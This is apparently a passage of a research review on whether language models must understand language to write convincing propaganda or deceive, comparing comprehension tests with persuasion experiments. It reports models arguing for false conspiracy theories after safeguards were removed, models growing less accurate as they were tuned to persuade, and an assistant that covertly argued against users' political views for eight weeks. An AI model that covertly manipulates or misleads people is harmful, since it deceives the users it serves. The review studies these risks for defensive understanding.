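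Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This selection helps show how badly models can do on easy questions, but it makes scores lower than a model's reliability on easy tasks in general. Reading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Someone asking a model for a false article without images would seldom run into these weaknesses.

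In their introduction, Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and with a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The formalization is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics line by line. It would be wrong to describe systems that contribute to such work as generally incapable of reasoning, but the work doesn't show that they can count mugs every time.

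These results are compatible because a proof has to succeed only once. A program can check a proof, and a mathematician can discard any number of failed attempts, whereas the exam's consistency score counts every attempt. The evidence as of late 2026 indicates that the best models can do very difficult work but are unevenly reliable, and that some of their failures are on tasks a child could do.

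### What the scores can tell us about misuse

Most tests of understanding measure a model's average or worst performance, on items that researchers chose because models find them hard. A propagandist who picks the best of several drafts gets text near the top of the model's ability, so even an accurate low score can be a poor guide to what the propagandist will publish.

Sinha and colleagues' best-of-100 score is a poor measure of understanding, but it illustrates rather well how a person can use an unreliable model by selecting from its outputs. RoBERTa did not need to be reliable because somebody would pick out its successes, though doing so required the answer key. A propagandist has something like an answer key for part of the job. They know the intended story, so they can tell whether a draft reports the polling stations as closed or open. But they have no such key for judging which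 of five acceptable drafts a stranger will believe. Selection will therefore remove most of the obvious errors, but its effect on how convincing the text is depends on how well the person can judge their readers.

The content of a test matters too. Choosing between "therefore" and "however" is much closer to writing a false argument than counting mugs is, and a model that mixed them up would produce visibly bad arguments. Pandia and colleagues found this fault in models built to fill in blanks, which nobody would choose for writing an article. Finding it in a model that people use for writing would be some evidence that the model needs a careful editor. Misra and colleagues' results for GPT-3 are more relevant, since GPT-3 could write articles, but judging which of two odd sentences about wugs is more probable is still quite different from writing one's own sentences about a familiar subject.

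Researchers also have to keep their prompts fixed so that they can compare models, but a person misusing a model can reword a failed request, ask for a different format or add an example. Yang and Wang's results suggest how much such changes can achieve, since a new set of answer options was enough to raise Opus 4.8 from 9 rejections to 30. A weakness that appears with one prompt is only an obstacle to misuse if it persists after changes like these.

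The 86% is more relevant than the 100% to a fraudster who leaves a model to correspond with victims alone, but it doesn't measure how well the model would handle that correspondence. Kelly and colleagues restricted their exam to single questions and deliberately left out tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. Because they selected questions that models had failed, the exam could make models look worse than they would be in a fraud. It could also make them look better, because no answer depends on what the model wrote last week. The mistakes differ in kind too, since forgetting the name of one's supposed daughter would probably give a fraud away, while miscounting mugs rarely would.

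A finding about model limitations would be reassuring about supervised misuse only if it showed that a model's best output was inadequate. To test this, a persistent user would have to ask a current model for many drafts of the sort of text a propagandist wants, and even the best draft would have to be no good. None of these studies attempted such a test. A comparable test for unsupervised fraud would have to follow whole conversations and count how many reach the end without a mistake that the victim notices. Either experiment would also need people to read the messages, because whether a draft is good enough to deceive depends on who reads it.

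## Experiments on people who read or talk with models

Since 2019, researchers have run experiments to measure how people respond to text written by models. Early ones collected ratings of a few hundred articles, while the largest recent study covered more than 91,000 conversations. These experiments bear on whether convincing deception requires robust understanding. If it does, weak models should persuade hardly anyone, and models should become less persuasive as they get more facts wrong.

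### Measuring a change of mind

Most of these experiments share a design. Researchers recruit people, usually through a website that pays them to take surveys, and ask how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment group, which reads or discusses a persuasive message, or a control group, which reads nothing or chats about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ on average only in the message, so the persuasion effect is the difference between their average final ratings.

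Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then removed the safeguards from a version of GPT-4o and instructed it to argue for the theory with some people and against it with others, chosen at random. Average belief started at about 55 out of 100. It rose 13.6 points, to 68.6, when the model argued for the theory, and fell 12.1 points, to 42.9, when it argued against. Because the groups were random, the final 25.7-point gap between them can be attributed to the model's instructions.

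The size of each effect is less certain because this experiment had no control group. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier studies in which people who chatted about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs. If a control group had stayed at 55, the two effects would be 13.6 points up and 12.1 points down. If it had risen to 57, they would be 11.6 up and 14.1 down, but the gap would still be 25.7.

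Researchers often compare studies that use different scales by dividing each effect by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out people's answers are. This can make similar shifts look very different. The rise of 13.6 points, or 14% of the scale's length, is 1.19 standard deviations, mainly because people who had all picked a conspiracy theory they were unsure about began with similar answers. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reported a shift of 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5 from one conversation about a universal basic income. That is 12% of the scale's length, but only 0.36 standard deviations.

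### Ratings of machine-written propaganda

One of the first of these experiments measured credibility rather than belief. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes a news article to fit a headline, date and publication. Paid raters scored 100 articles from propaganda websites and 100 that Grover wrote from the same kinds of details. Average trustworthiness was 2.19 out of 3 for the originals and 2.42 for Grover's articles. For ordinary news, raters rated the journalists' articles as more trustworthy than Grover's.

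Raters also scored how well each piece of propaganda matched its headline, date and author. Human-written propaganda scored 2.85 and Grover's scored 2.64, yet raters found Grover's more trustworthy. That supports the idea that readers forgive a good deal in fluent text. But raters judged whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a matter of style, and nobody checked whether they believed the stories.

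Zellers and colleagues also tested whether detectors could tell Grover's articles from human-written news. After training on 5,000 Grover articles, the best existing detector was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version of Grover that they retrained as a detector was right 92% of the time. A platform could use such a detector if it had collected plenty of examples from the propagandist's own model, but it would be little help to a reader looking at a single article.

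Goldstein and colleagues (2024) measured agreement by showing people in the United States propaganda that GPT-3 had written and asking whether they accepted its central claims. *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) summarises the result as showing that GPT-3 could produce highly persuasive text. GPT-3 also scored below chance on Misra and colleagues' sentences about invented animals, so a model can do poorly on a test of understanding and still write persuasive propaganda.

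Dönmez and Falenska's own experiment shows why the choice of measure matters. They took replies that had changed the poster's view from a Reddit forum where people invite others to do so, and had three older models answer the same posts. Crowdworkers thought the model's reply was more likely to change the poster's view in 83% of cases. But the posters never saw the models' replies, while the human replies had already changed their views. The models nearly always expressed trust in the poster, with phrases like "I understand your perspective", and the human replies seldom did, so the crowdworkers may have been rewarding politeness.

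*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives a more sober picture of these earlier models. It pooled seven studies, with 17,422 participants, that directly compared models with human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so models persuaded about as well as people. Results varied between studies much more than chance would explain, and seven studies are too few to say why with any confidence. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons involved GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

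### Conversations with newer models

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* later that year. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could stop after two exchanges and still be paid. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinion the most, by 11.8 points out of 100, while GPT-4.5 shifted it by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1.

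Fake news usually reaches people as an article, which cannot answer their objections. When participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4.5 instead of talking with it, the effect was about 6.9 points, two thirds of the effect of a conversation. Results from conversations therefore overstate the effect an article would have.

Making a model larger helped only modestly. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added 0.4. The training that follows pretraining could matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this later training were 3.5 points apart.

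Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model, on 56,283 conversations, to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the second model chose one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly equal to that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The method gives a propagandist a rough way to predict which of several acceptable drafts will persuade a stranger. But it requires tens of thousands of conversations with people whose opinions have been measured, and it added only 0.6 points on average to models that their developers had already trained extensively.

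Even before this extra training, Llama-3.1-8B's effect of 6 points was more than half of GPT-4.5's. That gap is much narrower than we would expect if persuasion depended on understanding as heavily as the reader of the negation study supposes.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared four models with campaign advertisements. The models raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees for state residents by 20 percentage points on average, and a video advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models had an effect of 13.6 points, against an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier experiment. But people spent far more time with the models. The advertisements ran for a minute at most, while a typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the model.

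Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set models a harder test by comparing them with 56 debaters who had each reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or a model. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the models shifted it by 4.6 points more. The debaters then spent about eight hours studying what the model would have said in their place, but the models still beat them by 4.1 points.

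The models' lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and pace. Normally the models wrote about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the difference between them was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. World-class debaters presumably understand "not", "however" and everything else on which models have failed tests, but this understanding gave them no advantage over models writing at the same length and speed.

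### More persuasive and less accurate

If volume persuades people, the content may not have to be right. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. The model rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

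| Change to the model | Change in persuasion effect | Change in share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 points, averaged over models | From 78% to 62% for GPT-4o (March 2025), compared with other strategies |
| Replacing GPT-4o (August 2024) with the March 2025 version | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Choosing the reply with the best predicted effect, in Llama models | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |
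| Training Llama models to copy successful conversations | No clear change | +4.9 percentage points |
| Telling the largest Llama model to make up information | No clear change | −2.5 percentage points |

The number of claims per conversation helps explain the apparent paradox in the first row. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the March version of GPT-4o to rely on facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. At 62% accuracy, 25 claims include about 15 true ones and 10 false ones. At 78%, 10 claims include about 8 true and 2 false. People who talked with the fact-heavy version therefore got roughly twice as many true claims and four or five times as many false ones.

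The models' persuasiveness doesn't seem to have come from falsehoods. Telling the largest Llama model to invent information made it slightly less accurate and no more persuasive (last row). This is a weak test, since the model's accuracy hardly changed. But across the whole study, after accounting for the number of claims a model made, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that false claims persuaded people better than true ones.

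Persuaders also faced almost no penalty for making false claims. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate, where 0 would mean no relationship. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive each type of persuader was than the number of accurate claims.

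Packing a conversation with claims may not work equally well for every model. Chen and colleagues gave models the same instruction to use facts and found that it made no overall difference. It slightly increased Claude Sonnet 4's effect but reduced GPT-4.1's from 17 percentage points to 13.

A model can become more persuasive while getting more things wrong. The March version of GPT-4o was the most persuasive model in the *Science* study, but it was markedly less accurate than its predecessor. This matters for misuse because a model's errors are not a reliable sign that it would be bad at propaganda.

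In a later experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, and the share of false claims it made in support of conspiracy theories fell from 23% to 6%. It must already have been able to avoid most of those falsehoods, so it would also be a mistake to read these errors as failures of understanding. More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among the models to which Hackenburg and colleagues gave identical further training, larger ones were both more accurate and more persuasive. But accuracy fell when people trained or instructed a model to persuade, as a propagandist would.

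### Arguments for false conclusions

Whether to raise the minimum wage is a matter of opinion, so persuading someone about it is deception only if the supporting claims are false. Conspiracy theories are closer to convincing false arguments. Costello and colleagues checked the theories their participants named and found that 91% were false.

Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference. The standard version raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against one. More recent models had larger effects. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories regardless of its instructions, and belief fell by 14.0 points. Claude had the largest effect of the four, although only 41% of its claims supporting the theories were false, compared with 89% of Gemini's.

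On average, the truth had no clear advantage. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth, but fully convinced few.

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory to 4.6 points and left the effect of arguing against it at 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to support the theory, it didn't, and often argued against it instead. Where it did support the theory, it kept about two thirds of its usual effect by selecting true facts and leaving out their context. This seems to conflict with the finding that false claims add nothing to political persuasion. A likely reason for the difference is that many true facts support each side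 of an argument about taxes, but few support a faked moon landing, so a model that cannot invent evidence has less to offer.

Costello and colleagues also found that the increase in belief was reversible. Immediately after the first experiment, the model told participants that it had misled them and rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. Outside experiments, people who read propaganda rarely get an immediate, personal correction from its source.

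The effects on sharing also differed from the effects on belief. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to publish it. After Claude or Grok had argued for the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it rose by about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. After the four models had argued against it, the proportion fell by 24 points. This is more encouraging than the results on belief, because false stories spread largely through readers passing them on, but it relies on what participants said they would do.

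### Persuasion outside a paid survey

Most of the effects so far come from answers that people gave minutes after a conversation they were paid to have, and these effects fade. In the *Science* study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In an American election experiment, about a third of the initial shift persisted some weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. The longest follow-up is in the experiments with debaters, where Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. The models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is no longer detectable. This fading is reassuring about lasting changes in political opinion, but it doesn't help against a false report that the polling stations have closed, which people need to believe for only one day.

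Some experiments have measured what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In two studies with 14,779 participants in total, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. When people in the expert-persuader experiments could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, those who had talked with a model gave 21.3 pence more on average than a control group, and those who had talked with a professional fundraiser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. These actions take little effort or money, and few people would change their vote as readily.

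Hackenburg and colleagues found no clear relationship between how much models changed people's opinions and how much they increased petition signing, either across 15 combinations of model and instruction or across eight persuasion strategies. With so few cases, they could have missed a moderate relationship. The fact-heavy strategy was among the best of the eight at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16 percentage points. Models mainly got signatures from people who already agreed with the petition. So the trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, which seems to come from the number of claims a model makes, may not apply to a campaign that wants its sympathisers to act.

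The largest remaining doubt concerns the use of paid conversations, which Velez and colleagues tested directly. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 Americans to use it. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to complete weekly tasks with the assistant, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, to get them used to it. For the next eight weeks, the assistant secretly argued against some participants' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others kept an ordinary assistant, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end, like those in the survey experiments.

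Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero, while a single conversation with open persuasion shifted it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points of support for a basic income of $1,500 a month.

Much of the difference arose because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the users who were supposed to see these arguments had seen one. Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% of those users had still seen none by the end. If the arguments had no effect on people who never saw them, the effect on the rest was about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations. That is only a sixth of the effect of an open conversation, so low exposure doesn't fully explain the difference. The arguments users saw were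 passing remarks, and the average user in this group had only two or three conversations that contained one.

Subtlety alone doesn't explain the result either. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant instructed to present it favourably. Participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect remained three weeks later.

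This experiment resembles a company secretly steering its own assistant more than a propagandist running a fake news site. Velez and colleagues paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, so ordinary users might encounter the arguments even less often. But a propagandist also has to get people's attention before any argument can work, and survey experiments pay for that attention. The assistant was held back because few people wanted to talk about basic income, and a better understanding of language would not have changed that.

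## Studies that measure comprehension and persuasion in the same models

Tests of understanding and experiments on readers have mostly used different models. Someone who thinks deception requires understanding can therefore reply that the models that persuaded people were not the ones that failed the tests. A study that measures both abilities in the same model would settle this. A single model that failed a fair test of the relevant understanding and still changed people's minds would refute the claim that persuasion requires understanding. Finding out whether better understanding makes a model more persuasive would require comparing many models.

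### Debates that changed minds

The best-known attempt is a study of debates by de Wynter and Yuan, published in final form in July 2026. Their 2025 preprint describes 51 debates. In 28 of them, a person debated GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 OpenAI model. For these debates, de Wynter and Yuan gave GPT-4 Turbo a formal dialogue model, a set of rules that limits each turn to certain moves, such as making a claim, asking for a reason or demanding that the opponent resolve a contradiction. Before each reply, GPT-4 Turbo wrote down what it took the opponent's position and strategy to be, and then its own. In another ten debates, a person faced ordinary ChatGPT, and in the remaining 13, GPT-4 Turbo debated an older version of GPT-4.

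The participants were not professional debaters, and they knew they were debating a model. They chose subjects on which they had strong opinions, from whether cats are better than dogs to whether the UK should legalise cannabis. GPT-4 Turbo argued the other side with instructions to be honest and make nothing up, but three participants thought it lied.

After the debates, participants said whether their position had changed, hardened or stayed the same. Of the 28 people who debated GPT-4 Turbo, 11% (about three) said their position had changed, but ten conceded the debate. The figure for changed positions with ChatGPT was 3%, which is hard to reconcile with ten debates, since one person would be 10%. With so few participants and no control group, this is weak evidence of persuasion.

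De Wynter and Yuan also played audio versions of the debate transcripts to three groups of five listeners. They used two similar male voices so that the models' polished writing would not give them an advantage. The group that did not know any speaker was an AI said that a debate had changed their position 62% of the time. The figure was 34% in the group that knew at least one speaker was an AI but not which, and 35% in the group that knew exactly which speakers were AIs.

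These percentages come from only 15 people, who each heard many debates, so one easily swayed listener could raise a group's figure a lot. The percentages also count changes in either direction, so they may include listeners who moved towards the human's side. On a five-point scale of agreement, the unaware group moved slightly in almost all debates, and the other two groups reported no change. The debates seem to have moved the unaware listeners a little, but the 62% cannot be compared with effects measured in controlled experiments.

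Listeners who only suspected that a speaker was an AI were as resistant as those who knew. One of the listeners who suspected complained that a speaker "sounds like he is quoting a politician". The unaware group is the closest match to misuse, because a propagandist hides the use of a model. Suspecting every unfamiliar article might protect readers about as well as a label would. However, these listeners had a definite warning, and readers with only a vague suspicion might also start doubting true reports.

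The people who debated the models also received this warning, which may be one reason so few changed their minds. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) avoids this problem because its 13 debaters at the University of Liverpool did not learn until afterwards whether they had faced a person or a model.

### Models as judges of the same debates

To measure comprehension, de Wynter and Yuan had five professional annotators pick out the arguments in each turn and score them. The annotators did not know that some of the speakers were models. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Phi-3.5 and a version of DeepSeek-R1 then did the same task with the same instructions.

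The study measures agreement with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that chance would produce. In its basic form,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose annotators give the top mark to 80% of arguments. A judge who always gives the top mark will agree with them 80% of the time, but kappa will be zero. The models had a similar fault, in that they gave one mark far too often. The table has the best result that any model achieved on each question.

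| What the judges scored | Best agreement between a model and the annotators (κ) |
|---|---|
| Does the speaker give reasons? | 0.30 |
| Are the reasons consistent? | 0.61 |
| Are they relevant? | 0.61 |
| Do they make the conclusion more likely? | 0.37 |
| How convincing is the argument? | 0.49 |
| Does the speaker answer counterarguments? | 0.34 |
| How many points does the argument deserve? | 0.48 |
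| Who won the debate? | 0.49 |

The annotators' agreement with each other averaged 0.86 on the first seven questions, far above any model's, but was only 0.41 on who won. On that question, GPT-4o therefore agreed with the annotators' majority verdict about as well as they agreed with one another, and the preprint is too harsh in calling its agreement with people "near-chance". The other models did worse, and some of their scores were zero.

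The models' verdicts also matched their own scores less often than the annotators' did. When annotators gave one speaker's arguments more points, they named that speaker the winner 73% of the time. The models did so 55% of the time on average, and o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which are trained to reason at length before answering, did so only 37% and 35% of the time. Models picked the second speaker as the winner in 62% of debates, compared with 37% for the annotators. The AI spoke second in its debates with people, so the models may have preferred an AI's arguments or whichever speaker came second. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) found that the order of arguments strongly biased models' rankings of them, and that even larger models struggled with the task.

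De Wynter and Yuan chose four judge models that had not taken part in the debates, so that no judge would favour its own arguments. This was a sensible precaution, but it leaves a gap in the evidence for the study's conclusion, because GPT-4 Turbo did the persuading and other models failed the test.

The *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues partly fills the gap. In it, GPT-4o changed people's political opinions, though the versions tested were later than the one that judged the debates. That earlier version was the best of the judges, but it was still unreliable at judging whether a speaker had given any reasons at all.

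### The same task in a different format

De Wynter and Yuan's earlier study, first posted in 2023, tested whether GPT-3 and GPT-4 could find arguments in reviews of scientific papers and in the authors' replies. In one task, the model had to mark the lines that made up each argument. In the other, it had to match each of the reviewer's arguments with the reply to it. The study reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it finds. A perfect score is 100.

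GPT-4 initially scored 70.6 at finding arguments, close to the 72.4 of the best specialised system, and 53.8 at matching them, well above the specialised record of 39.9. De Wynter and Yuan then changed the input and output formats but kept the task description the same. GPT-3 scored 39.9 at finding arguments when it had to copy out the lines and 62.0 when it could answer with line numbers. Asking for the matched pairs as a grid of ones and zeros produced a score of 9.9, below the 14 expected from random guessing. The models also did worse when given more than four worked examples, although the extra examples should have helped.

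The results do not establish De Wynter and Yuan's conclusion that the models were not reasoning about the arguments. If a review has 20 lines and the reply has 30, the grid has 600 cells, and a person who understood every argument could easily lose their place. Telling GPT-4 to work through the text line by line made its scores much steadier. De Wynter and Yuan attribute this to the fixed template that the instruction imposed, but a person would also do better working that way. The study does show that a high score in one format doesn't guarantee robust understanding. This finding offers little reassurance about misuse, however, because a propagandist doesn't need the model to fill in a grid.

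This study used the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which was also GPT-4 Turbo's opponent in the 13 debates between models. A model that lost track of arguments when the format changed therefore took part in debates that swayed some listeners, though nobody can tell which debater swayed them.

### Predicting what will convince people

Recognising a convincing argument is closer to a propagandist's work than labelling an argument's parts. Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) tested language models on this skill in *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?*, using 833 political debates from debate.org, where users argued and voted on who had done better. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 named the side that most voters found more convincing in 60.5% of debates. Individual voters agreed with the other voters 60.7% of the time, and random guessing among "pro", "con" and "tie" would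 be right 33.3% of the time. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was right 24.9% of the time.

The models also had to predict which side particular voters would take after reading a debate, given details such as age, religion and opinions on other issues. Neither GPT-4 nor crowdworkers did well, with 44% and 40% accuracy. When predicting voters' opinions before the debate, GPT-4 scored 43%, while a conventional statistical model trained on the same voters reached 58%, so the profiles contained a lot of useful information that GPT-4 and the crowdworkers missed.

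Rescala and colleagues proposed such tests as a quick way to estimate how persuasive a model is without running an experiment on people. That works only if models that are better at recognising good arguments are also better at making them. De Wynter and Yuan's results give reason to doubt this, so Llama 2's low score is weak evidence that its own arguments would fail. The GPT-4 result also matters for misuse, because a propagandist choosing between drafts could ask GPT-4 for a second opinion, which would be about as good as one random voter's.

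More recent models look much worse in Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*. The study uses the same Reddit forum as Dönmez and Falenska, where posters publicly mark the replies that change their view. Chen, Chen and Li took 3,016 pairs of replies, each pair consisting of one reply that had changed the poster's view and one that had not. Eight models played the part of the poster and judged each reply separately. Kappa ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Since half of the replies had succeeded, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.178 means that GPT-5.5 was right 59% of the time:

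κ = (0.589 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.178

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted too many replies that had failed, while GLM-4.7 rejected too many that had worked. All eight models were harder to convince when they judged as outside observers instead of playing the poster.

People and models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. But posters were more likely to change their minds when a reply brought in new material, whereas models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the original post. Models also gave more weight than posters did to a writer's credentials or experience. Purely emotional replies, which made up 1% of the total, persuaded 42% of posters, while the models predicted they would persuade only 24%.

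Chen, Chen and Li did not ask other people to predict the posters' verdicts, so we don't know whether a person would do better than GPT-5.5. Judging by the crowdworkers and voters in Rescala and colleagues' study, strangers seem to be poor at this too. The verdicts are also imperfect, because a reply counted as a failure even if the poster changed their mind later in the same conversation. Chen, Chen and Li warn against concluding that models are "defective reasoners". Their results are better evidence that a model is a poor substitute for a test audience. *Arguments that Alter Minds*, by Palta, Rankel and colleagues (2026), adds a complication, because it found that models' explanations affect what both people and other models find plausible.

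### GPT-3's missing hat and convincing stories

Two papers allow a comparison on the same model, since both used the largest version of GPT-3, called davinci, at the same randomness setting.

In *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity*, Schuster and Linzen (2022) tested whether GPT-3 kept track of what exists in a story. If Mary found a shirt at the store but didn't find a hat, the next sentence can describe the shirt as blue, but not the hat. GPT-3 chose the right continuation more often than chance, but the order in which the two items were mentioned affected its choices. People chose correctly almost every time.

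Schuster and Linzen then let GPT-3 write the next sentence, starting with "the". A linguistics student who did not know the purpose of the study marked what each expression referred to. After reading that Chris had managed to knit a hat but failed to knit a bag, GPT-3 wrote "The bag is not stuffed." The paper reports that 52.3% of expressions referred to something the context had introduced and 21.1% to something it had not. Its discussion treats the second figure as a share of continuations, not expressions. If it is a share of expressions, about 29% of those referring to either item referred to the one that did not exist (21.1 / 73.4).

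In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked untrained readers whether texts of a little over 100 words came from a person or from GPT-3. Readers were right 49.9% of the time overall, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 48% of the time for stories and 51% for news articles. When the model was GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, readers were right 62% of the time for stories.

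The readers' explanations suggest why they did not identify GPT-3's text by its mistakes. In a sample of 150 comments, 47% of the points were about form, such as spelling or tone, and only 25% were about content. They guessed "human" two thirds of the time. Of three short training methods, the most effective had readers practise on three texts and see the answers, and it raised accuracy only to 55%.

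Schuster and Linzen themselves pointed out that the same model could refer to hats nobody had found and write stories that readers took for a person's work about half the time. But their contexts were designed to cause such mistakes, so an ordinary story would probably contain fewer. Clark and colleagues measured whether readers recognised the source of the stories, not whether they believed the content.

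Closer reading might catch more. Dou, Forbes and colleagues responded to Clark and colleagues' result in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* with a method in which crowdworkers mark specific errors in machine-written text. People scrolling through news are unlikely to read that way. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest because current models write far better, but it shows that a model could pass as human despite a measured failure of understanding.

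### Whether the tests measure the right thing

People may also give answers that linguistic theory counts as wrong. In Schuster and Linzen's first experiment, the theory implied that "I doubt that Carla got a pet rat" should not be followed by "It is very noisy at night", because there may be no rat. Many participants accepted that continuation, apparently because they took the noise as a reason to doubt that Carla would want one. A model that made the same choice would have been marked wrong for interpreting the sentences as many people did. Schuster and Linzen wrote new items for their second experiment, which people answered as the theory predicts, so GPT-3's errors on those items are real failures.

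*Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning* (2023) reported that seven models performed at chance on simple questions that people mostly got right. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well or better than humans* (2026) re-examined a similar claim and argued that it had overestimated people and underestimated models. People and weaker models both struggled with questions that invited a reasonable inference beyond the literal words. The largest Llama 2 model was almost perfect when the analysis used the probabilities it assigned to answers.

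If this objection held for most tests, the models would have understood more than their scores suggested, and the studies in this section would no longer show persuasion without understanding. But the objection would also undermine the argument that models' limits are reassuring, because that argument starts from the claim that models do not understand.

A deeper objection is that persuading someone is itself a kind of understanding. A good persuader has to notice what the other person cares about and answer their objections. One of de Wynter and Yuan's participants praised the model's "good follow up questions for every point that I made". *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to detect whether persuasion was working in a conversation, the persuader's strategy and the listener's personality. A model with that information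 could adapt to its listener, although the probes cannot show that it does. Dönmez and Falenska's models expressed trust in almost everyone they answered, which looks more like a general tendency than a response to a particular person.

If this objection is accepted, the claim that models persuade without understanding is false, but only because "understanding" now includes whatever persuasion requires. Tests of negation, missing hats and argument labels would then measure something else, and a low score on them would still be a poor reason to expect weak propaganda. Researchers would need to test whether a model can tell what a given reader believes and which objection that reader will raise. Rescala and colleagues came closest by testing predictions about individual voters, and GPT-4 was right less than half the time. This ability may matter less than it seems to, since models in the *Science*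 study became barely more persuasive when given personal information about participants.

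## What records of actual misuse show

Outside experiments with paid participants, propagandists have to find their own audience. Evidence of how they use language models comes mainly from developers' reports on misuse of their products, platforms' announcements of account removals, counts of machine-written news sites, and studies of elections. These sources cover only the uses that someone detected or counted.

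### What the records leave out

Developers have the closest view of misuse because they can read both an operator's requests and the model's output. Mina (2026) points out in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that journalists who work from published material rarely see both. OpenAI began reporting on misuse in early 2024 and had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025, according to the American television station WPTV.

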